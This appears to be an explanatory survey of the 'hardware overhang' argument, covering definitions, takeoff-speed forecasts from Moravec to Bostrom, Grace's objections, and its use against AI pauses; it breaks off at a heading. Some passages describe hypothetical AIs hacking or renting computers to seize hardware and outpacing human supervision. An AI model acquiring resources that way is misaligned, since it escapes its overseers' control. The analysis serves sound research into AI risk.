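# The hardware overhang argument, from sudden takeoff to the debate over pausing AI

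## What a hardware overhang is

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that the best current AI does not use but that somebody could quickly put to use. Some writers call it a computing overhang or a compute overhang. The idea matters in debates about AI because an overhang might allow many copies of a new AI program to start running almost at once. Suppose a programmer finishes a program that can do a skilled person's work and needs one computer to run. If the world already has a million suitable computers, a million copies can run as soon as somebody has copied the file and paid for the machines. If it has only one, nobody can run a second copy until another computer is built.

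AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a research project on the future of AI, defines the term roughly as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone develops the software for them. The arrival of one powerful AI then probably means the arrival of many. The page also describes the alternative, in which the software comes first and the hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AI would then cost a great deal to build, and such systems would stay rare.

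Not everyone uses the term this way. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) reported that his friends gave different answers when he asked what it meant. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. He thought this definition was useless. One reason, raised in the discussion under his post, is that very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim is empty until one says which methods. He suggested instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. His definition is about training AI, whereas the AI Impacts definition is about running it.

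### Training a model and running it

A present-day AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Developers find good values for these numbers by training the model before they release it. During training, the computer runs the model on an enormous quantity of examples and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Afterwards, a computer runs the trained model each time somebody asks it something, which engineers call inference.

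The computation used in training and running a model is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the format computers use for decimals, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) explains, and a petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of them. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's design and the number of batches it processed, and the other uses the hardware and how long it ran. For example, a chip that performs one petaFLOP per second would need 10¹⁰ seconds, a little over 300 years,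 to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would finish in under twelve days.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts post by Stein-Perlman, guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to train and about 8 to run. If these guesses are near the truth, the machines that trained GPT-4 could have run about 1,250 copies of it as soon as training ended. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives a ratio of between 100 and 1,000 to one for AI models in general.

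*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calls this gap the training/inference asymmetry and gives a reason to expect it to widen. By the usual scaling rules, a developer who uses a hundred times as much compute for training will make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data. Finishing in the same time requires a computer a hundred times as large. But the new model needs only ten times as much compute to run, so once training ends, the larger computer can run ten times as many copies of the new model as the old computer could run of the old one.

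### What better methods do to old chips

A chip can become more useful after it is made because of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less compute. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the overhang debate, gives an example from outside AI. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that computers had become 43 million times faster at a benchmark problem in production planning between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Someone running the 2003 algorithms on a 1988 machine would have gotten a 43,000-fold speedup without new hardware. The wiki defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms arrive that can exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did.

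Researchers fold hardware and methods into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, Anson Ho's best guess for the second factor was that the training compute needed for a given capability was falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, a laboratory that bought no chips for a year but adopted every improvement could train as if it owned ten times as many. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms also cut the cost of running a model about threefold a year, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. At that rate, a data center that can run 1,000 copies of a system today could run 27,000 copies of an equally capable one in three years.

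Ho pointed out that a single multiplier is a simplification, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. He cited *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Where that pattern holds, a discovery adds more value to a chip in a large cluster than to one in a small cluster. Ho also suspected that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

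### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made these terms popular, used different ranges. According to Grace's (2014) summary in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. Some writers would therefore call a three-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

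Writers also disagree about when a takeoff begins. For Bostrom, it begins once human-level AI exists. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post on the term "overhang" noted that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, counts the acceleration before that point as part of the takeoff.

The speed of takeoff matters because a slow one would give people time to adapt, according to a textbook from CeSIA, a French center for AI safety. Developers who found a fault in their safety methods could correct it before AI became much more powerful, and governments would have time to coordinate. A fast takeoff might leave only days or hours to do this.

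### The two forms of the argument

"Hardware overhang" refers to two arguments. The classical form, which took shape between 1993 and 2012, is a prediction about how human-level AI will arrive. The pause form is a prediction about what follows a halt in AI training. Belrose (2023) put it forward in *AI pause will likely backfire*, and others used it against proposals for such a halt.

| | Classical form | Pause form |
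|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Computing hardware grows cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone knows how to build human-level AI. | While a rule forbids training more capable AI, chips grow cheaper and more plentiful, or methods improve, or both. |
| Premise 2 | The software arrives late, when one human-level system needs only a small share of the hardware that exists. | The rule ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it. |
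| Premise 3 | Whoever controls the software, or the AI itself, can quickly obtain much more of that hardware. | Developers can quickly bring the accumulated chips and methods to bear on new training runs. |
| Premise 4 | More hardware makes the AI much more capable, through more copies, faster copies or a larger system. | The resulting models are nearly as capable as they would have been if developers had worked up to them step by step. |
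| Conclusion | Human-level AI leads to a fast takeoff. | Progress after the pause is faster than it would have been without one. |

Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, explained the pause version of the argument with a hypothetical policy in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, then lift the ban completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train with significantly more compute than anyone could before it, and capabilities rise rapidly until they rejoin their old trend. The overhang at any moment is the gap between what AI can do under the ban and what it could do without one.

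Current trends can be used to estimate the quantities in Heninger's example. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. After five years at that rate, a fixed budget would buy a little over seven times as much computing performance. A narrower ban, on large training runs only, might let research on methods continue. If methods improved twofold a year, the bottom of Ho's range, they would contribute another factor of 32 over the five years, and the same budget would buy about 235 times as much effective compute as at the start. Premise 4 of the pause form is the claim that a laboratory could turn all of that into capability at once.

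The two arguments have the same structure. A stock builds up behind a barrier, the barrier falls, and people (or an AI) use the stock quickly. In the classical form, the barrier is missing insight, which nobody imposed and whose arrival nobody can predict. In the pause form, the barrier is a written rule, which may have an expiry date and which a government can lift in stages. If the rule lasts and nobody can evade it, the stock is never released. Stein-Perlman made this explicit in a post on cruxes, writing that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if the limit gives way suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been.

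The two forms also differ in how the stock of hardware is used. The classical form is mainly about running AI. Once the software exists, spare computers can run more AI workers or run them faster. The pause form is mainly about training, which is why Stein-Perlman proposed measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. The pause form also doesn't require human-level AI. It compares how AI develops with and without a pause, and it could hold for a pause at any level of capability.

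People who use the pause form to argue against pausing add the claim that rapid progress is bad, which is not part of either conclusion. Heninger gave the usual reasons for this claim. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to one level of capability before the next appeared.

### What can pile up

Chips are the most visible kind of backlog. They may sit idle, do other work, or belong to so many owners that no single AI project can use more than a fraction of them. *An illustrative model of backfire risks* covers the last case by splitting AI capability into three factors: dollars spent, FLOP per dollar, and capability per FLOP. A shortfall in spending leaves an "investment overhang", which a developer can use up by paying for more of the existing chips. The post assumes that takeoff starts at a fixed level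 of capability, so a world that reaches that level by spending heavily does so with less efficient chips and methods, and has more room to improve both once takeoff begins.

Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate unused, either because nobody has discovered them or because nobody has yet applied them at full scale. The discussion under *Taboo "compute overhang"* also distinguishes the backlog before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level AI, from the backlog after it. Before AGI exists, the backlog consists of insights that would let somebody build it with less compute than the largest available training runs use. After AGI exists, the backlog is the room that the first, crude version has to improve its own methods on the hardware it already runs on. Rapid progress of the second kind, with AI improving AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed,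 is called a software intelligence explosion.

A backlog can also consist of uses for AI that society has not yet taken up or adjusted to. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls this a "capability overhang" and defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. As a sign of the gap, the company reported that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. This gap depends on habits, skills and access, so it can shrink without a new chip or model as people begin to use more of what existing systems can do.

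## The classical argument, 1993 to 2012

The overhang argument grew out of an older forecast, in which researchers estimated the date of human-level AI from the price of computers. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, summarized the reasoning. According to this argument, computers more powerful than a human brain will become cheap within the next several decades, and somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, which puts human-level AI before 2060. They found versions of this "hardware argument" in the work of Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. Critics answered that having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. The overhang argument came from accepting that objection and asking what would happen to the hardware while the software was still missing.

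### Forecasts from the price of computers

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) contains the best-known arithmetic. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects about a million edges and movements in an image and processes about ten images a second. Vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection. A computer doing the retina's work would therefore have to carry out:

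1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec put the retina's processing at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This only loosely supports the estimate, because nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

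The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, but he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their hardware cost about $1,000, and he projected from the trend that this would happen in the 2020s.

Moravec also had a reason to expect the software to follow. His *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his book on robots, opens with the claim that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers could not afford better machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text, recognized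 speech and steered vehicles began to work.

Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, fits the hardware argument less well because he thought the "most critical bottleneck" was a general theory of problem solving. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost about $10 million and that the price would halve about every four years. He thought the theory might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years to find. After that he allowed five or ten years for a machine that could work on improving itself, and a few more for one that could solve problems about as well as a human.

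He then estimated how fast such machines would change the world. Developers would need about ten years to build 10,000 duplicates, enough to match the world's computer scientists. From there, the artificial researchers would help make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers would pay for more artificial researchers. He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years. With a modest budget of $10 million a year, at a time when 10,000 machines cost $100 million, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold by then. His takeoff lasts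 about two decades and does not depend on spare hardware, because somebody has to build every additional machine.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the forecast that reached the widest audience. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress. Vinge based his dates largely on the hardware trend and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also reported that experts disagreed widely about how much hardware was required. At a 1992 workshop, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority expected parity in ten to forty years, as Moravec did. Another minority thought single neurons might do so much computing that existing machines fell short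 by a factor of ten billion.

### Hardware grows while the software is late

In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) named Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers as critics of the idea that cheap hardware would lead to human-level software. Vinge had already accepted part of their point in 1993. He thought writing the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is the premise of the overhang argument, but Vinge did not ask what the extra power would do. He expected rapid change because intelligent machines would design better ones.

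Solomonoff could have concluded from his own prices that a long wait for the general theory would remove the ten years of construction from his timetable. If the theory had come quickly and developers had built a human-level machine by 2005, each copy would have cost about $310,000, and 10,000 copies about $3.1 billion. If the theory takes the full fifty years and the machine arrives in 2045, a copy costs about $300 after fifteen halvings from the starting price, and 10,000 copies cost $3 million. A single laboratory could afford them all at once.

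The calculation assumes that hardware keeps improving until the software exists. Vinge gave a reason to doubt this. If engineers cannot automate complex design work, they may become unable to design better chips, and hardware progress would level off. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) lists this as one of four scenarios for the future of computing. In this scenario, the difficulty of the software would limit the overhang as well as delay the AI.

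### Spare hardware and self-improvement

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risks of self-improving AI, made spare hardware part of a theory of takeoff. He did so in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later published as a book. Yudkowsky called a fast takeoff a "hard takeoff" and expected its main cause to be self-improvement. When people improve a program at a steady rate, its ability *y* rises along a straight line, *y* = *mt*. When the program improves itself, the rate depends on how able it already is:

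dy/dt = my

The solution is an exponential curve, like compound interest. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would either die out or run away, because growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader pointed out that the equation has no threshold between these outcomes. Growth of 2% a year and growth of 2% an hour both satisfy it, with different values of *m*. The equation alone therefore gives no reason to expect a takeoff within days unless something else makes the rate high. Yudkowsky suggested several things that could, including a sudden gain in hardware.

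Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then exploits software flaws to take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or it legally rents a great many computers. If it gains 10,000 times as much computing power, but uses the extra power so inefficiently that it improves itself only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement to its code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, which speeds up the next improvement. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can start a chain reaction.

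The outcome depends on how much a program gains from extra hardware. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the 1993 essay with notes he wrote in 2003, includes a half-joking law that a software system's maximum effectiveness grows with the logarithm of the hardware's speed and memory. A thousandfold increase in hardware would then add only as much as the previous thousandfold increase did. Yudkowsky agreed that crude programs behave this way. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

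He used evolution as evidence about better-designed minds. The human brain is only about three times as large as the brain of a typical primate of human size, so natural selection did not need enormous increases in processing power to reach human intelligence. He warned that the comparison was problematic, since people may think better than chimpanzees mainly because human brains are better organized. The example supports the claim that hardware helps good software, but it does not show how much a given AI would gain from a given number of chips.

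Yudkowsky also described an overhang in speed. A neuron fires about 100 times a second, while a 2008 processor took about 2 billion steps a second, or 20 million times as many. He suspected that the brain uses so many neurons at once largely to make up for their slowness. If so, a well-designed program on a mid-sized cluster might think much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than a brain. Because hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory", finding the right program could produce a sudden jump in AI capability.

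A reader objected that the brain's parallel processing is real computation, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a few fast processors could not replace it. If the reader was right, one should measure an overhang by comparing total computing power, as Moravec did, and the surplus in 2008 was small or did not exist, whereas it was already large if Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky gave no duration for the takeoff and wrote that he did not believe anyone could calculate one.

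### Early and soft, or late and sharp

By 2010 the hardware part of the old forecast seemed to be on schedule. In July, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, told an AI conference that computers had reached petaflops, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, and still appeared to be following Moravec's trend. If one operation counts as one instruction, a one-petaflop machine has ten times the power Moravec assigned to the brain. But nobody had written a program with anything like human ability to run on one. In October, Shulman and Sandberg presented their paper at a philosophy conference in Munich and asked how such a gap between hardware and software would affect the speed of takeoff.

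They first examined how much better hardware had improved AI. Sandberg reported that the link existed but was weak in many areas. Faster machines had produced impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. The growth of the computer industry had also drawn more talented people into the field. However, better software had often brought larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

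They attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, meaning steps that cannot begin until others finish. Progress depends on rare inventions, and a researcher must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people can do in ten years. If this is right, progress will be slow, irregular and hard to predict.

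Shulman and Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the hardware it gets, because more hardware lets it run faster, become larger or work as several copies. On this assumption, the speed of takeoff depends on how much unused hardware exists when the first human-level AI appears.

If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI should run on the largest machine its developers can afford, leaving little computing power for copies. The intelligence explosion, the process in which AI designs ever better AI, can then at first go no faster than hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, hardware should pass the level of the brain and keep improving. Whoever finds the missing insight can then immediately run many copies of the AI, or very fast ones. The conclusion was that a singularity would be soft if it came early and sharp if it came late. Sandberg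 thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

Vinge's report of the 1992 workshop suggests one way human-level AI could arrive without surplus hardware. If computers were ten billion times too weak to match a brain, and their power doubled every 18 months, they would have needed about fifty years to catch up. Human-level AI would then have been delayed by the hardware, so there would be no surplus when it arrived.

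An early singularity could also be sharp, because training an AI takes more hardware than running it. Moravec had suggested that manufacturers might train robot programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer. At that ratio, the developers of the first human-level AI could run about a thousand copies on the same hardware, even if they trained it as soon as they could afford to. Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion therefore holds only if brain-level hardware comes fairly soon and running an AI takes about as much hardware as creating it.

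Sandberg considered the late, sharp case dangerous because years of disappointing AI would leave most societies unprepared. Developers would have little time to make the AI safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to neglect safety. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described the same temptation in a paper on arms races between states. Giving an AI more computing power would let it run at superhuman speed or as many copies, which would speed up research but leave people unable to supervise it in detail. A government that feared losing the race might provide the extra computing power anyway.

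Sandberg listed possible safeguards, including limits on arms races and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", the steady doubling of what a chip can do. He doubted that anyone would want to slow it, or that institutions would maintain expensive protections against a breakthrough most people considered unlikely.

The alternative was to develop some form of AI earlier, while hardware was still scarce. Researchers could try to remove the software obstacles, but he reasoned that if this were easy, somebody would already have done it. They could also work harder on brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. Emulation depends more on scanning technology and raw computing power than on a theory of intelligence. But if neuroscience advanced too slowly, hardware would accumulate in the meantime.

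### The overhang as a count of copies

Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, used the argument in a general case for rapid takeoff. They wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, so there might be enough hardware to run the first AIs at far more than human speed. Copies would then spread until they filled the available machines. Owners would keep buying computing power until one more AI earned less than it cost to run, or the AIs might obtain machines in other ways, such as by hacking.

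In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon developed this outline into a chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, and called the surplus a "computing overhang". They also used chess to show how much computation better algorithms can save. Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level in 1997. In 2003 the program Deep Junior did so with about 15 billion, a hundredth as many. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue was twice theirs. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, so any figure for its speed in ordinary instructions is a rough conversion.

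If hardware prices halved every 18 months, a dollar bought 16 times as much computing power in 2003 as in 1997. With the hundredfold gain in software as well, the money that paid for one player of Kasparov's strength in 1997 would have paid for about 1,600 in 2003.

The size of a hardware overhang follows from a similar calculation. Suppose that in year 0 a project can just afford the hardware to run one human-level AI, but nobody knows how to write the software. The price of computing power halves every 18 months, and the software arrives in year 15. The price has halved ten times by then, so the same budget runs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, copies. In general:

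copies = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time is how long hardware takes to double in power for the same price. The result is very sensitive to both quantities:

| Delay before the software arrives | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 years | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 15 years | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 |
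| 30 years | about 1.07 billion | about 1.05 million | 1,024 |

With the usual 18-month doubling, a three-year delay lets the project run four copies, which is hardly enough for a sudden takeoff, while a thirty-year delay lets it run about a million. Halving the rate of hardware progress has the same effect as halving the delay, so Sandberg's safeguard would cut the 1,024 copies in the example to 32. At the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the example's fifteen-year delay would give about 400 copies.

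A thousand copies working at human speed around the clock would put in as many hours as about 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks. Solomonoff thought that several thousand people at most were responsible for progress in computer science, so these copies could roughly double the field's workforce. The project might instead try to run one copy a thousand times as fast, which would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. This works only if the program can divide its thinking among many processors. Even then, steps that must be done in sequence might slow the AI as they slow human researchers, since it would still have to wait for experiments.

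### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation depends on four further premises. The software must come as a single late step, and the existing hardware must be the right kind to run it. The owners of that hardware must be able to redirect it quickly, and weaker versions of the software must not already be using that hardware.

The single late step is the most demanding of these. Let *b* be the computing power that the best-funded project can afford and *r* the power that one human-level AI needs with the best software known. The project can run *b*/*r* copies. If *r* falls gradually as methods improve, the project can run its first AI as soon as *r* falls to *b*, however long that takes, and *b*/*r* is then 1. A surplus appears only if a single discovery takes *r* from above *b* to far below it, and the surplus can be no larger than the saving from that discovery. To start with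 a thousand copies, the project needs a discovery that cuts the hardware required at least a thousandfold, or that makes possible something no amount of hardware could do before.

Chess developed differently. The first machine to beat Kasparov in a match was a single purpose-built computer with 256 special chips, and cheap programs of the same strength came years later. The rare inventions that Shulman and Sandberg described make a large final step more likely than steady improvement would. But if human-level AI needs ten such inventions, the size of the final step depends on how much the last one adds.

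Whether the hardware is usable also depends on the program. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about a thousand for anything else, so counting its chess speed as general computing power would overstate its capacity about 3,000 times. He also estimated that a program equivalent to the brain would need 100 million megabytes of memory, so a fast machine with much less could not hold it. A program that constantly passes data between its parts might also run badly on computers scattered across the internet, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's example.

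Moravec's history of AI shows that existing computing power can take a long time to reach AI programs. Even after 1990, when AI researchers could afford better machines, the power available to their programs grew year by year. It did not jump to the level of the best supercomputers, because the owners of those machines had more valuable uses for them.

A human-level AI would be in a stronger position than those early programs because it could earn money. By Salamon and Bostrom's reasoning, its owner could outbid other users for any machine on which a copy produced more value than the machine cost. Getting the machines could still take months if their owners had signed long contracts or needed to adapt their systems, and each machine the AI's owner rented would tend to raise the price of the next.

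The same reasoning applies to AI that precedes human-level software. If a program that does half of a clerk's job earns more than its hardware costs, its owner will have bought machines for it, and few will be idle when human-level software arrives. The new software could replace the old on those machines, perhaps very quickly, since the owners would already be equipped to run AI. But each machine would go from doing half of the job to doing all of it, a much smaller change than going from doing no useful work to doing a whole person's job.

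## Bostrom's version and the first objections, 2014 to 2018

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the overhang part of a general account of how quickly a machine might improve. He thought, in chapter 4, that a takeoff was more likely to last minutes to years than decades, partly because of unused hardware and unused text. Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book, objected that a project would have used up both before its AI reached human level. Most of the debate over the next four years was about whether she was right.

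### The rate of improvement

Bostrom modeled progress with a single equation, which Grace restated in *Superintelligence 6*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so the same effort produces less improvement when recalcitrance is high. Progress can speed up because optimization power rises or because recalcitrance falls.

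Bostrom expected the effort to improve AI to grow once AI neared human level, because success would attract money and researchers. Later the machine would reach what he called the crossover, after which it would do more to improve itself than everyone else did. From then on, each gain in its ability would add to that effort.

He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and gave three ways this could happen. A single algorithmic insight might be all that was missing. A project might buy orders of magnitude more hardware. And a machine that could read well might quickly absorb the contents of the internet. This last possibility is a content overhang, in which the unused resource is text people have already written.

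*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), which Bostrom wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, treats the computing overhang and self-improvement as separate reasons to expect a sudden transition. In the equation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, spare hardware lowers recalcitrance and self-improvement raises optimization power.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so any numerical example has to invent some. Let human level be level 1, and let recalcitrance be the number of researcher-years it takes to raise the machine by one level. A hundred people work on the machine. The machine itself does the work of 100 people at level 1, 200 at level 2, and so on. At level *I* and recalcitrance *R*, it improves at this rate:

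dI/dt = (100 + 100*I*) ÷ *R*

If *R* is 1,000, the machine starts by gaining 0.2 levels a year. If cheap hardware cuts *R* to 10, it starts by gaining 20 levels a year. Solving the equation gives these times:

| Recalcitrance | Level 1 to level 10 | Level 10 to level 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 throughout | 17 years | 22 years |
| 10 up to level 10, then 1,000 | 62 days | 22 years |
| 10 throughout | 62 days | 81 days |
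| 1,000 times the current level | 73 years | 878 years |

The second row shows a hardware overhang that runs out. The machine reaches level 10 in two months and then needs 22 years of ordinary progress to reach level 100. The whole takeoff is fast only if level 10 is already far beyond human ability or something else keeps recalcitrance low after the spare hardware is used up.

The last row follows a variant that Benthall proposed, in which each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, but growth becomes linear, here about 0.1 levels a year, when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance, which is too strong. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from brain-enhancing drugs and, eventually, from improvements to brain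 emulations.

Benthall also argued that a machine cannot get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself. Rewriting can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. After that, the machine needs more hardware and better data from outside, and Benthall suggested that both might become harder to find as it improved. In Bostrom's two overhangs, by contrast, the hardware is already for sale and the text is already online. Benthall's argument therefore does not rule out a takeoff that starts with an overhang, provided the overhang still exists when the machine reaches human level.

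### Why would the resources still be there?

Grace doubted that it would. She wrote in the reading group's discussion that a machine able to read quickly at human level would presumably have read most of the internet already, while it was less capable and still learning to read. Similarly, she argued that if computing power was cheap, useful and able to make up for some weakness in the software, a project would probably be using a lot of it before its AI reached human level. She agreed that the gains would be huge if human-level AI appeared fully formed, without having used any of these resources along the way.

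She attacked a premise that Bostrom's argument needs, that the machine becomes intelligent first and gets its hardware and text afterwards. If a project adds them as it goes along, the fast stretch in the second row of the table still happens, but somewhere below level 1. People would then see a weak AI become a less weak one, and the machine would have no easy gains left when it reached human level.

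One participant replied that there might be a threshold. Programs below human level might be unable to learn from what they read, or the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it did not work at all until it suddenly did. The resources would then be useless below the threshold and very valuable above it. But the same participant saw that this reply "pushes back the rhetorical buck". The threshold itself now needs an explanation, and the overhang cannot be that explanation, because it exists only if the threshold does.

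In 2014, researchers could have tested for a threshold by giving existing programs more text and computing power and seeing whether they improved. Shulman and Sandberg had already found that programs improved this way in chess, text processing and computer vision. This supported Grace's view but did not settle the matter, because a program can get better at translation by seeing more sentences and still be unable to learn chemistry from a textbook. The threshold might lie between those two abilities.

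The participant also suggested that a human-level AI could get resources its makers could not afford, by earning money or stealing. Grace assumed in her objection that the project was already rich enough to buy whatever would help. The reply works for what the participant called "9 men in a basement", but not for a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would already have the money. A list of the leading AI projects and their budgets would have shown which case was more realistic.

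Someone else argued that the AI would be superhuman anyway. Suppose a project has already given its machine all the text and hardware it can use, and the machine still thinks less well than a person. When its thinking reaches human quality, it will also have read everything and run much faster than a brain, so its overall ability will be far above human. This is plausible, but it makes the jump smaller, because just before that moment the machine had the same hardware and reading and thought only slightly less well. By most practical tests, it would have passed human level some time earlier.

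One participant in the group replied that the overhang could appear after the AI did, because programmers usually get a new program working first and make it efficient later. The participant had seen database queries go from hopelessly slow to a few seconds, and guessed that tuning could make a new AI a thousand times more efficient. If the AI had first run on $100 million of hardware, a government willing to spend $100 billion could supply another factor of a thousand. Together, these would give the AI a millionfold increase in about two years, without any self-improvement.

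Another participant asked why nobody would have done the tuning earlier, on the slightly weaker system that came before. The answer depends on how much of the old system's code the new one keeps. The hundredfold software gain in chess between Deep Blue and Deep Junior is a rough comparison. It was a tenth of the guessed gain and took three times as long.

Bostrom's case also relied on growing effort, so Grace looked for evidence of its effect. Funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little sign of this in measures of the technology's progress. She also used Google as an example of how far an organization can be from the crossover. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, a 10% better search engine saves 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would get a strong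 feedback loop only if its products did most of its employees' work.

### Money on the table

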